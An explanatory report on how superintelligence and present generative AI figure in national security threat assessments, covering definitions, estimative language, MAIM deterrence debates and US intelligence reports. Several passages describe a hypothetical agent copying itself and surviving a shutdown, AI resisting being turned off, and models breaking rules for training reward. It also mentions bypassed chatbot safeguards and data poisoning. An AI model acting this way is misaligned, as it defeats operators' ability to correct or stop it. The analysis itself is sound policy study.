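# Superintelligence and Present-Day Generative AI in Security Threat Assessment

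## What do the terms mean, and how does a threat assessment work?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, is already in wide use, including by fraudsters and state-linked hackers. Governments have to consider both when they assess security threats. Generative AI gives familiar adversaries better tools, while superintelligence might upset the balance of power between states or escape human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which draws heavily on ideas from nuclear deterrence, names three AI threats to national security: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Distinguishing such threats requires agreed definitions, which are not yet fully settled.

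### Kinds of technology and levels of ability

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) describes generative AI as "models capable of creating original content", such as long text, high-quality images, and realistic video and audio. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, explains that these models learn patterns from existing data and produce new material that reflects them. They can also write computer code, which may be their most important output for security purposes, since a model that can write software can also write malicious software.

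*Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, defines frontier AI as the most capable AI systems available at a given time. A model can therefore stop counting as frontier AI when a competitor releases a better one. The Federation also acknowledges that the frontier is hard to locate, because abilities are uneven and difficult to measure.

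An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, using tools, to reach a goal. A plain generative model, asked for a fraudulent email, returns text that a person must send. An agent with access to an email account could find the addresses, write the messages, send them and change its approach after reading the replies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also distinguishes agents from earlier generative models by their ability to act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to. Its definition includes "little to no human oversight", a condition that the Federation of American Scientists leaves out. A system whose every step a human approves is therefore an agent under the Federation's definition but may not be under the Singapore one.

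Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of AI ability. The Singapore group defines AGI as "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans", which implies a high degree of autonomy and the capacity to do most paid remote work. The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) called it an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang define superintelligence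 as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

Superintelligence differs from AGI mainly in that it must far outperform people across most cognitive work, whereas AGI must only roughly match them. Neither term describes well a system that is somewhat better than people at most things.

Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Bostrom compares the machine with the best human brains, while Hendrycks and his co-authors compare it with humans in general. The Singapore glossary has the strictest requirement for breadth, "any cognitive work far beyond human level", so a system that far outperformed everyone at everything except comedy would meet the other two definitions but not this one. Some writers also vary their own wording. A page after their definition, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe superintelligent AI as "surpassing humans in nearly every domain", omitting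 the word "vastly", so a system only slightly better than people would now qualify. The Singapore group warns that authors use these terms in non-equivalent ways.

Generative AI is a kind of technology, defined by what it produces and how, while superintelligence is a level of ability, so it is a mistake to treat them as rival categories. Bostrom deliberately left open whether superintelligence would be reached with a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. Similarly, "jet" names a type of engine and "supersonic" names a speed. Some jets are supersonic, so it would make no sense to ask an air force which of the two worried it more. A future model that generated text and code and outperformed the best humans in practically every field would be both generative AI and superintelligence. If its developers gave it tools and a goal, it would also be an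 agent. Bostrom's cultured tissue could be superintelligent without being generative AI in the usual sense.

An analyst who files "generative AI" under present risks and "superintelligence" under future ones is sorting by date and ability, though the labels don't make this clear. The scheme works as long as every generative system falls well short of superintelligence, but it has no category for a generative system that reaches superintelligence.

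### What a threat assessment contains

A threat assessment is an analytic judgment of who or what could do harm, by what means, how likely the harm is and over what period. The best-known public example is the American annual report on worldwide threats, which the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires. The National Intelligence Council, which works under the Director of National Intelligence, prepares the report with the other intelligence agencies. The 2026 edition uses information available up to March 14, and policymakers can get more in a classified setting. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation houses the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team maintains common standards for over 1,700 analysts across government.

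Analysts usually consider both capability and intent, because an actor that wants to do harm but lacks the means poses a different problem from one that has the means but has not decided to use them. The U.S. Intelligence Community judges, for example, that al-Qa'ida and ISIS still intend to attack the United States, but that years of counterterrorism operations have weakened their ability to train and send operatives. It therefore considers lone attackers already living in the country the most likely threat. Iran's missile program is an example of the reverse. Before the American and Israeli military campaign of 2026, Iran had developed space-launch vehicles that could have led to a usable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so".

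The pairing of intent and capability works quite well for criminal or hostile use of generative AI. The intent still belongs to a person or a state, and AI changes the capability. The pairing works much less well for an uncontrolled system, because there may be no adversary whose plans an intelligence service could discover. The Federation of American Scientists, which treats threat as one term in a larger formula for risk, notes that in some views of AI's future, a system's motives would no longer come directly from human intent.

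The assessment window is the period that an assessment covers. The American report focuses on threats "primarily during the next year", but allows for cases where attention now could prevent something worse later. It also looks beyond that year, projecting that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Still, the window limits what readers can infer when an assessment omits a threat. An analyst who expects superintelligence in ten years and one who thinks it impossible could both honestly sign the same one-year assessment.

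### Words of likelihood

Intelligence analysts mostly express probability in words. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a much-cited essay on the practice, a briefer describes a foreign airfield. He uses "almost certainly" when saying what kind of airfield it is, because he is 90 percent sure. He uses "possible" or "probably" when discussing whether the foreign government will lengthen the runways, because that government may not have decided.

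Both countries have since assigned numbers to the words. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that all US intelligence agencies must follow. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Range |
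|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
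| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The US and British scales look similar but do not match. An event with a 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the two phrases would give a minister rather different impressions. The airfield judgment in the CIA essay, put at 90 percent, would no longer be described as "almost certainly" true on either scale. The UK government says it uses words rather than numbers alone because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data and a bare "55%" would look too precise.

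On this reading, the American assessment puts the chance that official border crossings "probably" remain the main entry point for illegal drugs at 55 to 80 percent, and the chance that hostile cyber actors "almost certainly" will continue their operations at 95 percent or more. One reason not to read "probably" as a measurement comes from a practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments. The practitioner recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and thinks its gradations are finer than anyone can forecast. This is one person's experience, and an analyst may respect the ranges without printing them.

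The likelihood of an event is also distinct from an analyst's confidence, which is how solid the grounds for the judgment are. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. ODNI forbids American analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers might confuse them. The two still constrain each other. In an invented example from the National Intelligence University, an analyst can sensibly have moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to call the invasion "almost certain" with low confidence.

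American analysts must also, where appropriate, name indicators. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a forecast threat is coming closer, such as troops massing on Sylvania's border. ODNI wants signs that would change the analyst's judgment if detected, which makes it harder to explain away bad news later.

### Misuse, loss of control and uplift

Misuse means a person or state intentionally using AI to cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts that in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks. This counts as misuse because people chose to attack, even though the AI did much of the work.

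Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Suppose a company sets an agent to manage its servers, the agent copies itself to machines elsewhere, and the copies keep running after the engineers order a shutdown. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an engineering study, compares two official definitions that would classify this example differently. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers the example as soon as the shutdown fails. Bengio and colleagues require that the system operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", so the example would not qualify if the engineers could see how to find and delete every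 copy.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but argues for analyzing them separately from misuse because the risk arises within the AI system rather than with an outside user. It also allows that a system out of control might itself enable cyberattacks or the production of weapons, which are harms that misuse can cause too.

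Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with the tools already available. To measure it, researchers might give a laboratory planning task to two groups of novices, one with ordinary internet access and the other with an AI model as well, and compare the results. The comparison matters because a model that merely repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because, according to Bengio and colleagues, tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than a finding of uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the term implies that AI makes people more capable, which experiments do not always show.

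Developers act on such tests through capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, set in advance, that trigger new precautions when a system reaches them. One threshold might be the ability to help substantially with cyberattacks. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Unlike an indicator, which only requires an analyst to reconsider a judgment, a threshold requires someone to act, though one test result can serve as both.

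### What AI systems can do in December 2026

The leading systems of December 2026 write and debug software, analyze scientific literature, produce realistic synthetic media and, as agents, carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Singapore group reported in July that new models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, and that models outscored PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons. AI companies had also begun to use AI to oversee other AI internally. Models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, so frontier abilities soon become widely available. Published figures become outdated just as quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably finish coding tasks that take a human programmer about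 half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and agents have since moved well past that. Performance remains uneven, and the Federation of American Scientists observed in May that a model may solve a hard coding problem once and fail on a closely related one the next time. Current systems therefore still fall short of Bostrom's "practically every field", although they already beat specialists in single fields.

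## How do national security strategists use the word superintelligence?

Strategists describe superintelligence mainly by how it would change the balance of power between states, since nobody can yet examine one. Some treat it as a weapon to acquire, others as a danger to every country, including the one that builds it. Many American strategy papers discuss much the same systems under the name AGI, while technology companies have begun using "superintelligence" for personal assistants. These uses lead to quite different advice, so readers of a policy document have to work out which one the writer means.

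### A prize that decides wars

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and forceful case that superintelligence would give the leading country a major military advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and improve their successors so fast that superintelligence would soon follow, a process he and others call an intelligence explosion. The leading country would then have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers working day and night, some of them on weapons, and might make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

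Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that in a very fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough. He thought this could hold even against nuclear powers, because better sensors might find their submarines, tiny drones might sabotage their missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived.

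The coalition won with equipment that factories had already built and soldiers had trained on, whereas a superintelligence would start with designs. Aschenbrenner addressed this gap with a second forecast: robots would automate labor and set off an industrial explosion. He also thought superhuman hacking might shut down older militaries without new hardware. His argument holds only if at least one of these predictions is true.

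The political scientist James Fearon disputes the nuclear part of this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that nobody could realistically test a plan to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal at once. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect computers from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb, so even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research center, commissioned the collection with RAND, an American policy research organization.

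In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that anyone can judge whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state. They suggest that people who speculate about it might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's forecast either, and Fearon can at least point to existing countermeasures.

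Strategists also disagree about how long a lead would last. A writer for Lawfare, an American national security publication, argues that rivals copy digital technology even faster than they copied earlier weapons, so a temporary lead brings little reward. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise proposes a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI, in which a country gains by spreading AI through its economy and institutions. Aschenbrenner agreed that secrets leak, and expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American labs improved their security. He differs from his critics mainly over how much could happen during a lead of a few months, which depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible and how fast it would be.

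Aschenbrenner also took loss of control seriously, but saw the remedy as winning by a comfortable margin. He thought the democracies could use part of a two-year lead for safety research, but that a two-month lead would be too short for them to slow down. He considered an international safety treaty fanciful.

Similar thinking appears in official American statements. Rendall and colleagues quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. They also quote President Donald Trump's September 2026 statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Neither phrase contains the word "superintelligence", though both present AI as something that one country wins.

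### A danger to every state

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They accept much of Aschenbrenner's account of what superintelligence could do, and conclude that other powers would never let one state have it alone. They warn that a rival state could use superhuman AI researchers to invent "superweapons" and become as dominant as the Conquistadors were over the Aztecs. They also warn that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, and that developers could lose control of an AI system, especially while AI is designing its own successors with little human oversight.

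Their strategy combines deterrence with nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, and with efforts to keep the United States competitive. They call the deterrence scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and expect to escape devastating retaliation. The newer scheme works as follows:

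1. A state begins a project that could give it sole control of superintelligence. The clearest sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own.
2. Its rivals conclude that they are in danger either way. If the project succeeds, the state may dominate them, and if the builders lose control, the AI threatens everyone.
3. The rivals spy on the project and warn that they will disrupt it.
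4. If the work continues, they climb an escalation ladder. They might begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and finally strike targets that have nothing to do with AI.
5. Knowing all this in advance, the state holds back or accepts inspections.

States already have the means of attack, such as spies, malware and missiles. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that frontier data centers are too large and hot to put underground easily, and describes security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. But the project that the scheme would deter does not yet exist. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from today's AI-assisted research, in which people still take part. Nobody has built the superweapons either.

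The three threats depend on future technology to different degrees. A terrorist could get dangerous help from a model well short of superintelligence, but a state could hardly dominate all its rivals without something close to it. Loss of control falls in between. An AI agent of ordinary ability might evade its operators for a while, but it would need to be far more capable to threaten a country's survival.

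### Would the threat of sabotage work?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its warnings about superintelligence. Abecassis's main objection concerns the red line, the point at which rivals would attack. Rivals must be able to see it, and nobody must be able to reach superintelligence without crossing it. If AI does 60 percent of a lab's research this year and 70 percent next year, a foreign government has no clear point at which to attack. Under the scheme, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept inspectors, but Abecassis finds this circular, because rivals would need the inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

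Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence can survive some vagueness. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no one has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. Continuing talks could make the threshold clearer, and early, limited sabotage would warn a state that it had gone too far. Their answer deals fairly well with vagueness but less well with visibility, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, while automated research in a foreign data center may look much like any other computing.

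Sabotage might also only delay a project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also restore a copy of a model saved before an attack. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he concedes are a small sample, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other and both continued, but more slowly.

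Researchers at RAND are even more skeptical. Mazarr and two colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, a critique Mazarr recalls in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They added that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having the enemy destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on defending its data centers, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They still expect the threat of sabotage to deter states in practice, but this argument shows only that sabotage can delay a project.

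Critics also argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney say that a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line and that MAIM has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that such comparisons miss the point, because MAIM relies on stopping a project early and does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who sabotaged it. Mazarr objects to this reliance on acting early, and he and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks the nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, and that MAIM would make striking first a permanent policy.

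Hendrycks and Khoja blame the tension on the race and think that states with no agreed rules would lash out sooner. This assumes that governments already see a rival's superintelligence as a mortal threat, or soon will. Rendall and colleagues write that, without concrete evidence, policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in China. Mazarr finds that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms so far. If that is right, teaching each to regard the other's data centers as mortal threats could create some of the fear that the scheme is meant to manage.

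Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, begins with mutual promises not to attack AI projects. It adds better intelligence, continued investment so that neither side falls far behind, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and protecting AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to knock out. Hendrycks and Khoja advise nearly the opposite, that states should avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could read as drastic escalation.

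The disagreement comes partly from the definition. Mazarr describes superintelligence as AI able to perform thousands of functions "as well as or in some cases dramatically better than humans". That is a much lower standard than being vastly better at nearly everything, and AI could meet it one function at a time. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through "a thousand incremental steps", with no single moment that would justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion that could put one country far ahead of the rest. Under Mazarr's definition, today's systems may already be partway to superintelligence, so two analysts could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about how close the danger is.

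Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Foreign governments could monitor those more easily, but the world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

Rendall and colleagues give loss of control more weight than most writers on international relations. Scholars in that field call world politics anarchic because no authority stands above states. A country with a decisive lead in superintelligence might end the anarchy by ruling the others, but if the AI escaped control, it might rule instead. It could do so without hating anyone, because having more resources and not being switched off would help it reach almost any goal. Their evidence from existing systems is limited to warning signs, such as models that knowingly break rules to obtain a training reward. These signs fall far short of showing that an AI would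 rule the world, and Rendall and colleagues accept that misaligned superintelligence is not a foregone conclusion. They want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race.

### RAND's five problems

One of the main security treatments of superintelligence uses the term AGI, so a search for the word "superintelligence" would miss it. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a U.S. Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) defines AGI as having "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence" across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, uses nearly the same wording. RAND's definition of AGI therefore includes both superintelligence and systems that only match human ability. Mitre's descriptions of his five problems make it possible to sort them by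 the level of ability they require, though he does not do so himself.

| Problem | What Mitre describes | Does it need superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden, decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back | Perhaps, though superhuman skill in hacking alone might be enough |
| Systemic shifts | AI changes how militaries compete, for example by helping forces that hide or those that search for them | No, if many forces adopt less capable AI |
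| Empowered nonexperts | A "malicious mentor" guides novices toward dangerous weapons | No, expert-level help would do |
| Artificial entities | An AI acts independently and may resist being turned off | Not for independent action, but perhaps for an AI that nobody could stop |
| Instability | Rivals racing for dominance misjudge each other and come to blows | No, leaders only have to believe that it is near |

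The case that superintelligence is necessary is strongest for wonder weapons, but one of Mitre's own examples shows that even this case is uncertain. He imagines a lab announcing a model that can supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 percent. None of them would be better than the best humans, but together they might overwhelm a country's cyberdefenses. It is unclear whether Bostrom, who does not count companies and other groups as superintelligent, would count this workforce, but the classification would hardly matter to a defense ministry.

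In discussing systemic shifts, Mitre draws on military history to argue that adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first, which weakens the case for treating superintelligence as a prize. On empowered nonexperts, he cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, although progress in other fields is lowering the practical barriers. Both problems could become serious while superintelligence is still far off, so a government that waits for it before preparing could act too late.

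### Is the wait more dangerous than the arrival?

Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House collection that if beliefs alone can cause a crisis, the worst danger may come before AGI exists. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan independently across many fields, and calls the time before it the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know that something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. A state that cannot distinguish a rival's defensive measures from offensive ones will assume the worst, and the rival will respond in kind. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A rival's AI capabilities are even harder to judge because, unlike missiles, they cannot be counted.

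She therefore prefers a faster move to AGI, provided governments can track each other's progress through published evaluations and signs of how much computing power each is using. Once AGI exists, leaders could use it to model how an adversary might interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so make fewer mistakes.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the same collection that his argument does not depend on the terms AGI and ASI, which "mean so many things to so many people" that they are not always useful. He thinks the problem is speed, and that companies already cut corners to keep up with each other. They now typically give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage allows that better testing procedures explain some of the change. He adds that the safety policies of OpenAI,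 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. He expects the consequences to grow as AI moves from office work into national security.

The collection's editors see that much depends on whether competition makes openness less likely. Kreps's case is weak on this point because she assumes a moderate level of transparency, but acknowledges that a state that opens up may lose out to one that keeps its secrets. A fast, secret race would combine the danger she describes with the one Brundage describes. Brundage's evidence comes mostly from companies, though, and does not show that a slower contest between governments would be calmer. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest that some openness could come from a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance through verifiable watermarks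 or separate hardware.

Kreps and Brundage also assume very different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone tries to shorten it. If Kreps is right about the source of the danger, states already face it, and a threat assessment should cover what governments believe about superintelligence as well as the technology itself. Karl Mueller also treats such beliefs as a danger, arguing that a government that fears an AI-enabled disarming strike may attack to prevent it, even if such a strike is impossible.

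### Superintelligence as a brand name

Companies, meanwhile, have applied the word to much more modest things. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises everyone a "personal superintelligence", in practice an agent that works around the clock on matters such as its owner's health, finances and hobbies. Zuckerberg's own agent watches him exercise and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, and the baking example does not require an intellect far beyond the best human one. Writing in Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) described this as a "more domestic vision" than that of rival labs.

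Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg uses the word in a sense closer to the usual one. He writes of AI "beyond human capacity" that will make discoveries, and he lists keeping humanity in control among the risks. He also imagines a "cybersecurity superintelligence", which would excel in only one field and so would not meet the definitions of Bostrom or of Hendrycks and his co-authors. A reader can easily attribute the importance of superintelligence in the usual sense to the assistant.

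Zuckerberg also borrows from the language of security. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in his essay. Strategists usually apply the phrase to states, but Zuckerberg mainly means a balance between individuals and large institutions. He argues that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, all systems would become safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends nonproliferation for much the same abilities. Zuckerberg's argument has some force for software that its owners can repair quickly, but less for biological weapons, because people cannot fix their bodies' vulnerabilities the way they fix software.

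In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, starts from a conventional definition of superintelligence but advocates a "humanist" version. He defines this elsewhere as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". That is a design goal that may or may not be achieved, so an analyst who read it as a description of the system would be assuming that humans will not lose control. Suleyman himself accepts that keeping control may require sacrifices, and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put control ahead of maximum capability.

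*Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), published by the opinion publisher Project Syndicate, also calls for "domain-specific superintelligence". The term is close to a contradiction by the usual definitions. A brilliant medical system could save many lives without upsetting the balance of power.

Security writers show little sign of adopting these phrases. Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's essay, but only for a remark about slowing geopolitical rivals. Security writers' own loose use of "superintelligence" seems to have developed separately. Mazarr sets a lower bar for the term, and RAND uses "AGI" to include superintelligence. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) uses "strong AI" and "AGI" when he forecasts a system that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade or less. An analyst who wants to know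 what the armed forces think about superintelligence therefore has to search for "strong AI" and "AGI" as well.

Zweibelson's forecast also uses superintelligence in its simplest sense, as a stage of technology that may arrive and that governments should prepare for. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, includes AGI or superintelligence within five years among the possibilities governments should plan for, without assuming that any country will win a race to build it or lose control of it.

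| Sense | Who uses it | What an analyst needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Zweibelson; *AI National Security Scenarios* | When might it arrive, and what would show that it was close? |
| Prize | Aschenbrenner | How large an advantage would a lead bring, and for how long? |
| Hazard | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang; Rendall and colleagues | Could anyone control it, and would rivals attack to stop it? |
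| Brand name | Meta; Suleyman at Microsoft | What can the product actually do? |

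## What do American and British threat assessments say about each risk?

The American intelligence agencies did not use the word "superintelligence" in their main public report of 2026, although strategists argue about the subject at length. They also wrote surprisingly little about hostile uses of generative AI. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has spoken publicly about both present misuse of AI and future systems that might escape control, and he treated them as separate risks.

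### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment* does not contain the terms "superintelligence", "general intelligence" or "AGI". It discusses AI for about one of its 34 pages, in a chapter on technology that also covers quantum computing.

Most of that page is about competition. The agencies argue that global leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that other powers' progress is challenging this advantage. They consider China the most capable competitor and think it aims to take the lead by 2030. They say it is spreading AI at home and abroad, using a large pool of talent, extensive data and government money. They add that only a few regions develop and make the advanced chips that the best models need, so the United States and China both want to produce their own.

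The agencies give generative AI one sentence, which defines it and notes the worldwide interest in it. They then warn that humans must "maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", but do not explain what might cause humans to lose that control. They report that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which they call a significant shift in modern warfare, but they don't name the conflicts or the countries. They add that AI could help design weapons, affect cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They say such uses need "careful human engineering" before anyone deploys them widely, to reduce the risk of AI autonomy.

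In both warnings, the agencies say only what people ought to do, not how likely they think loss of control is. It is also unclear whether they had drones or general-purpose models in mind.

The chapters on cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, so the assessment contains hardly more about AI-assisted hacking than about superintelligence. The agencies note that ransomware groups have moved to faster, high-volume attacks, and that synthetic biology and genome editing could produce new biological threats, but they don't connect either trend with AI.

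Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, filled part of the gap when she presented the report to the Senate on March 18. In her opening statement (ODNI, 2026), she said she expected AI to accelerate cyber threats and cited an August 2025 extortion campaign in which hackers used an AI tool against targets that included governments, health care providers and religious institutions. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) attributes the operation to China, but Gabbard's written statement names no country.

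Gabbard also went further than the report on control. The report had only urged humans to stay in charge, while she spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". It is unclear which machines she meant, but she went on to discuss AI in weapons design and targeting, so she may have had autonomous weapons in mind rather than a rogue general-purpose system.

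Defense One found AI far more prominent in the 2026 report than in those of 2024 and 2025, mainly as something that affects every other threat. But it found no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation, even though such material had spread widely across social media since the earlier reports. In 2024 the agencies expected governments to use generative AI to repress their critics abroad, and officials at that year's hearing discussed AI in election interference and terrorist videos. The 2025 report still mentioned Russian deepfakes. The space these reports give a danger is therefore a poor guide to how serious it is.

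Outside readers disagreed about the purpose of the AI page, though they agreed that AI matters because of what people and states do with it. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, approve of its treatment of AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries, a military term for anything that makes existing forces more effective, but complain that the report as a whole hedges on current cyber operations. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a geopolitical contest in which AI, quantum computing and advanced chips are the main ingredients of national power. Her reading fits the text more closely, since the agencies devote more of the page to China and chips than to anything an adversary might do with AI.

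### The Homeland Threat Assessment

The Department of Homeland Security has covered the misuse of generative AI in much more detail, but its latest *Homeland Threat Assessment*, which looks ahead to 2025, dates from October 2024. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the department expected hackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their malware, their searches for weak points in software and their ways of tricking people. It expected China and Russia to use the technology for influence campaigns aimed at Americans, and both foreign terrorists and domestic extremists to use it for recruitment. It also warned that users had got around the rules that stop chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions, and that attackers had tampered with public data used to train models.

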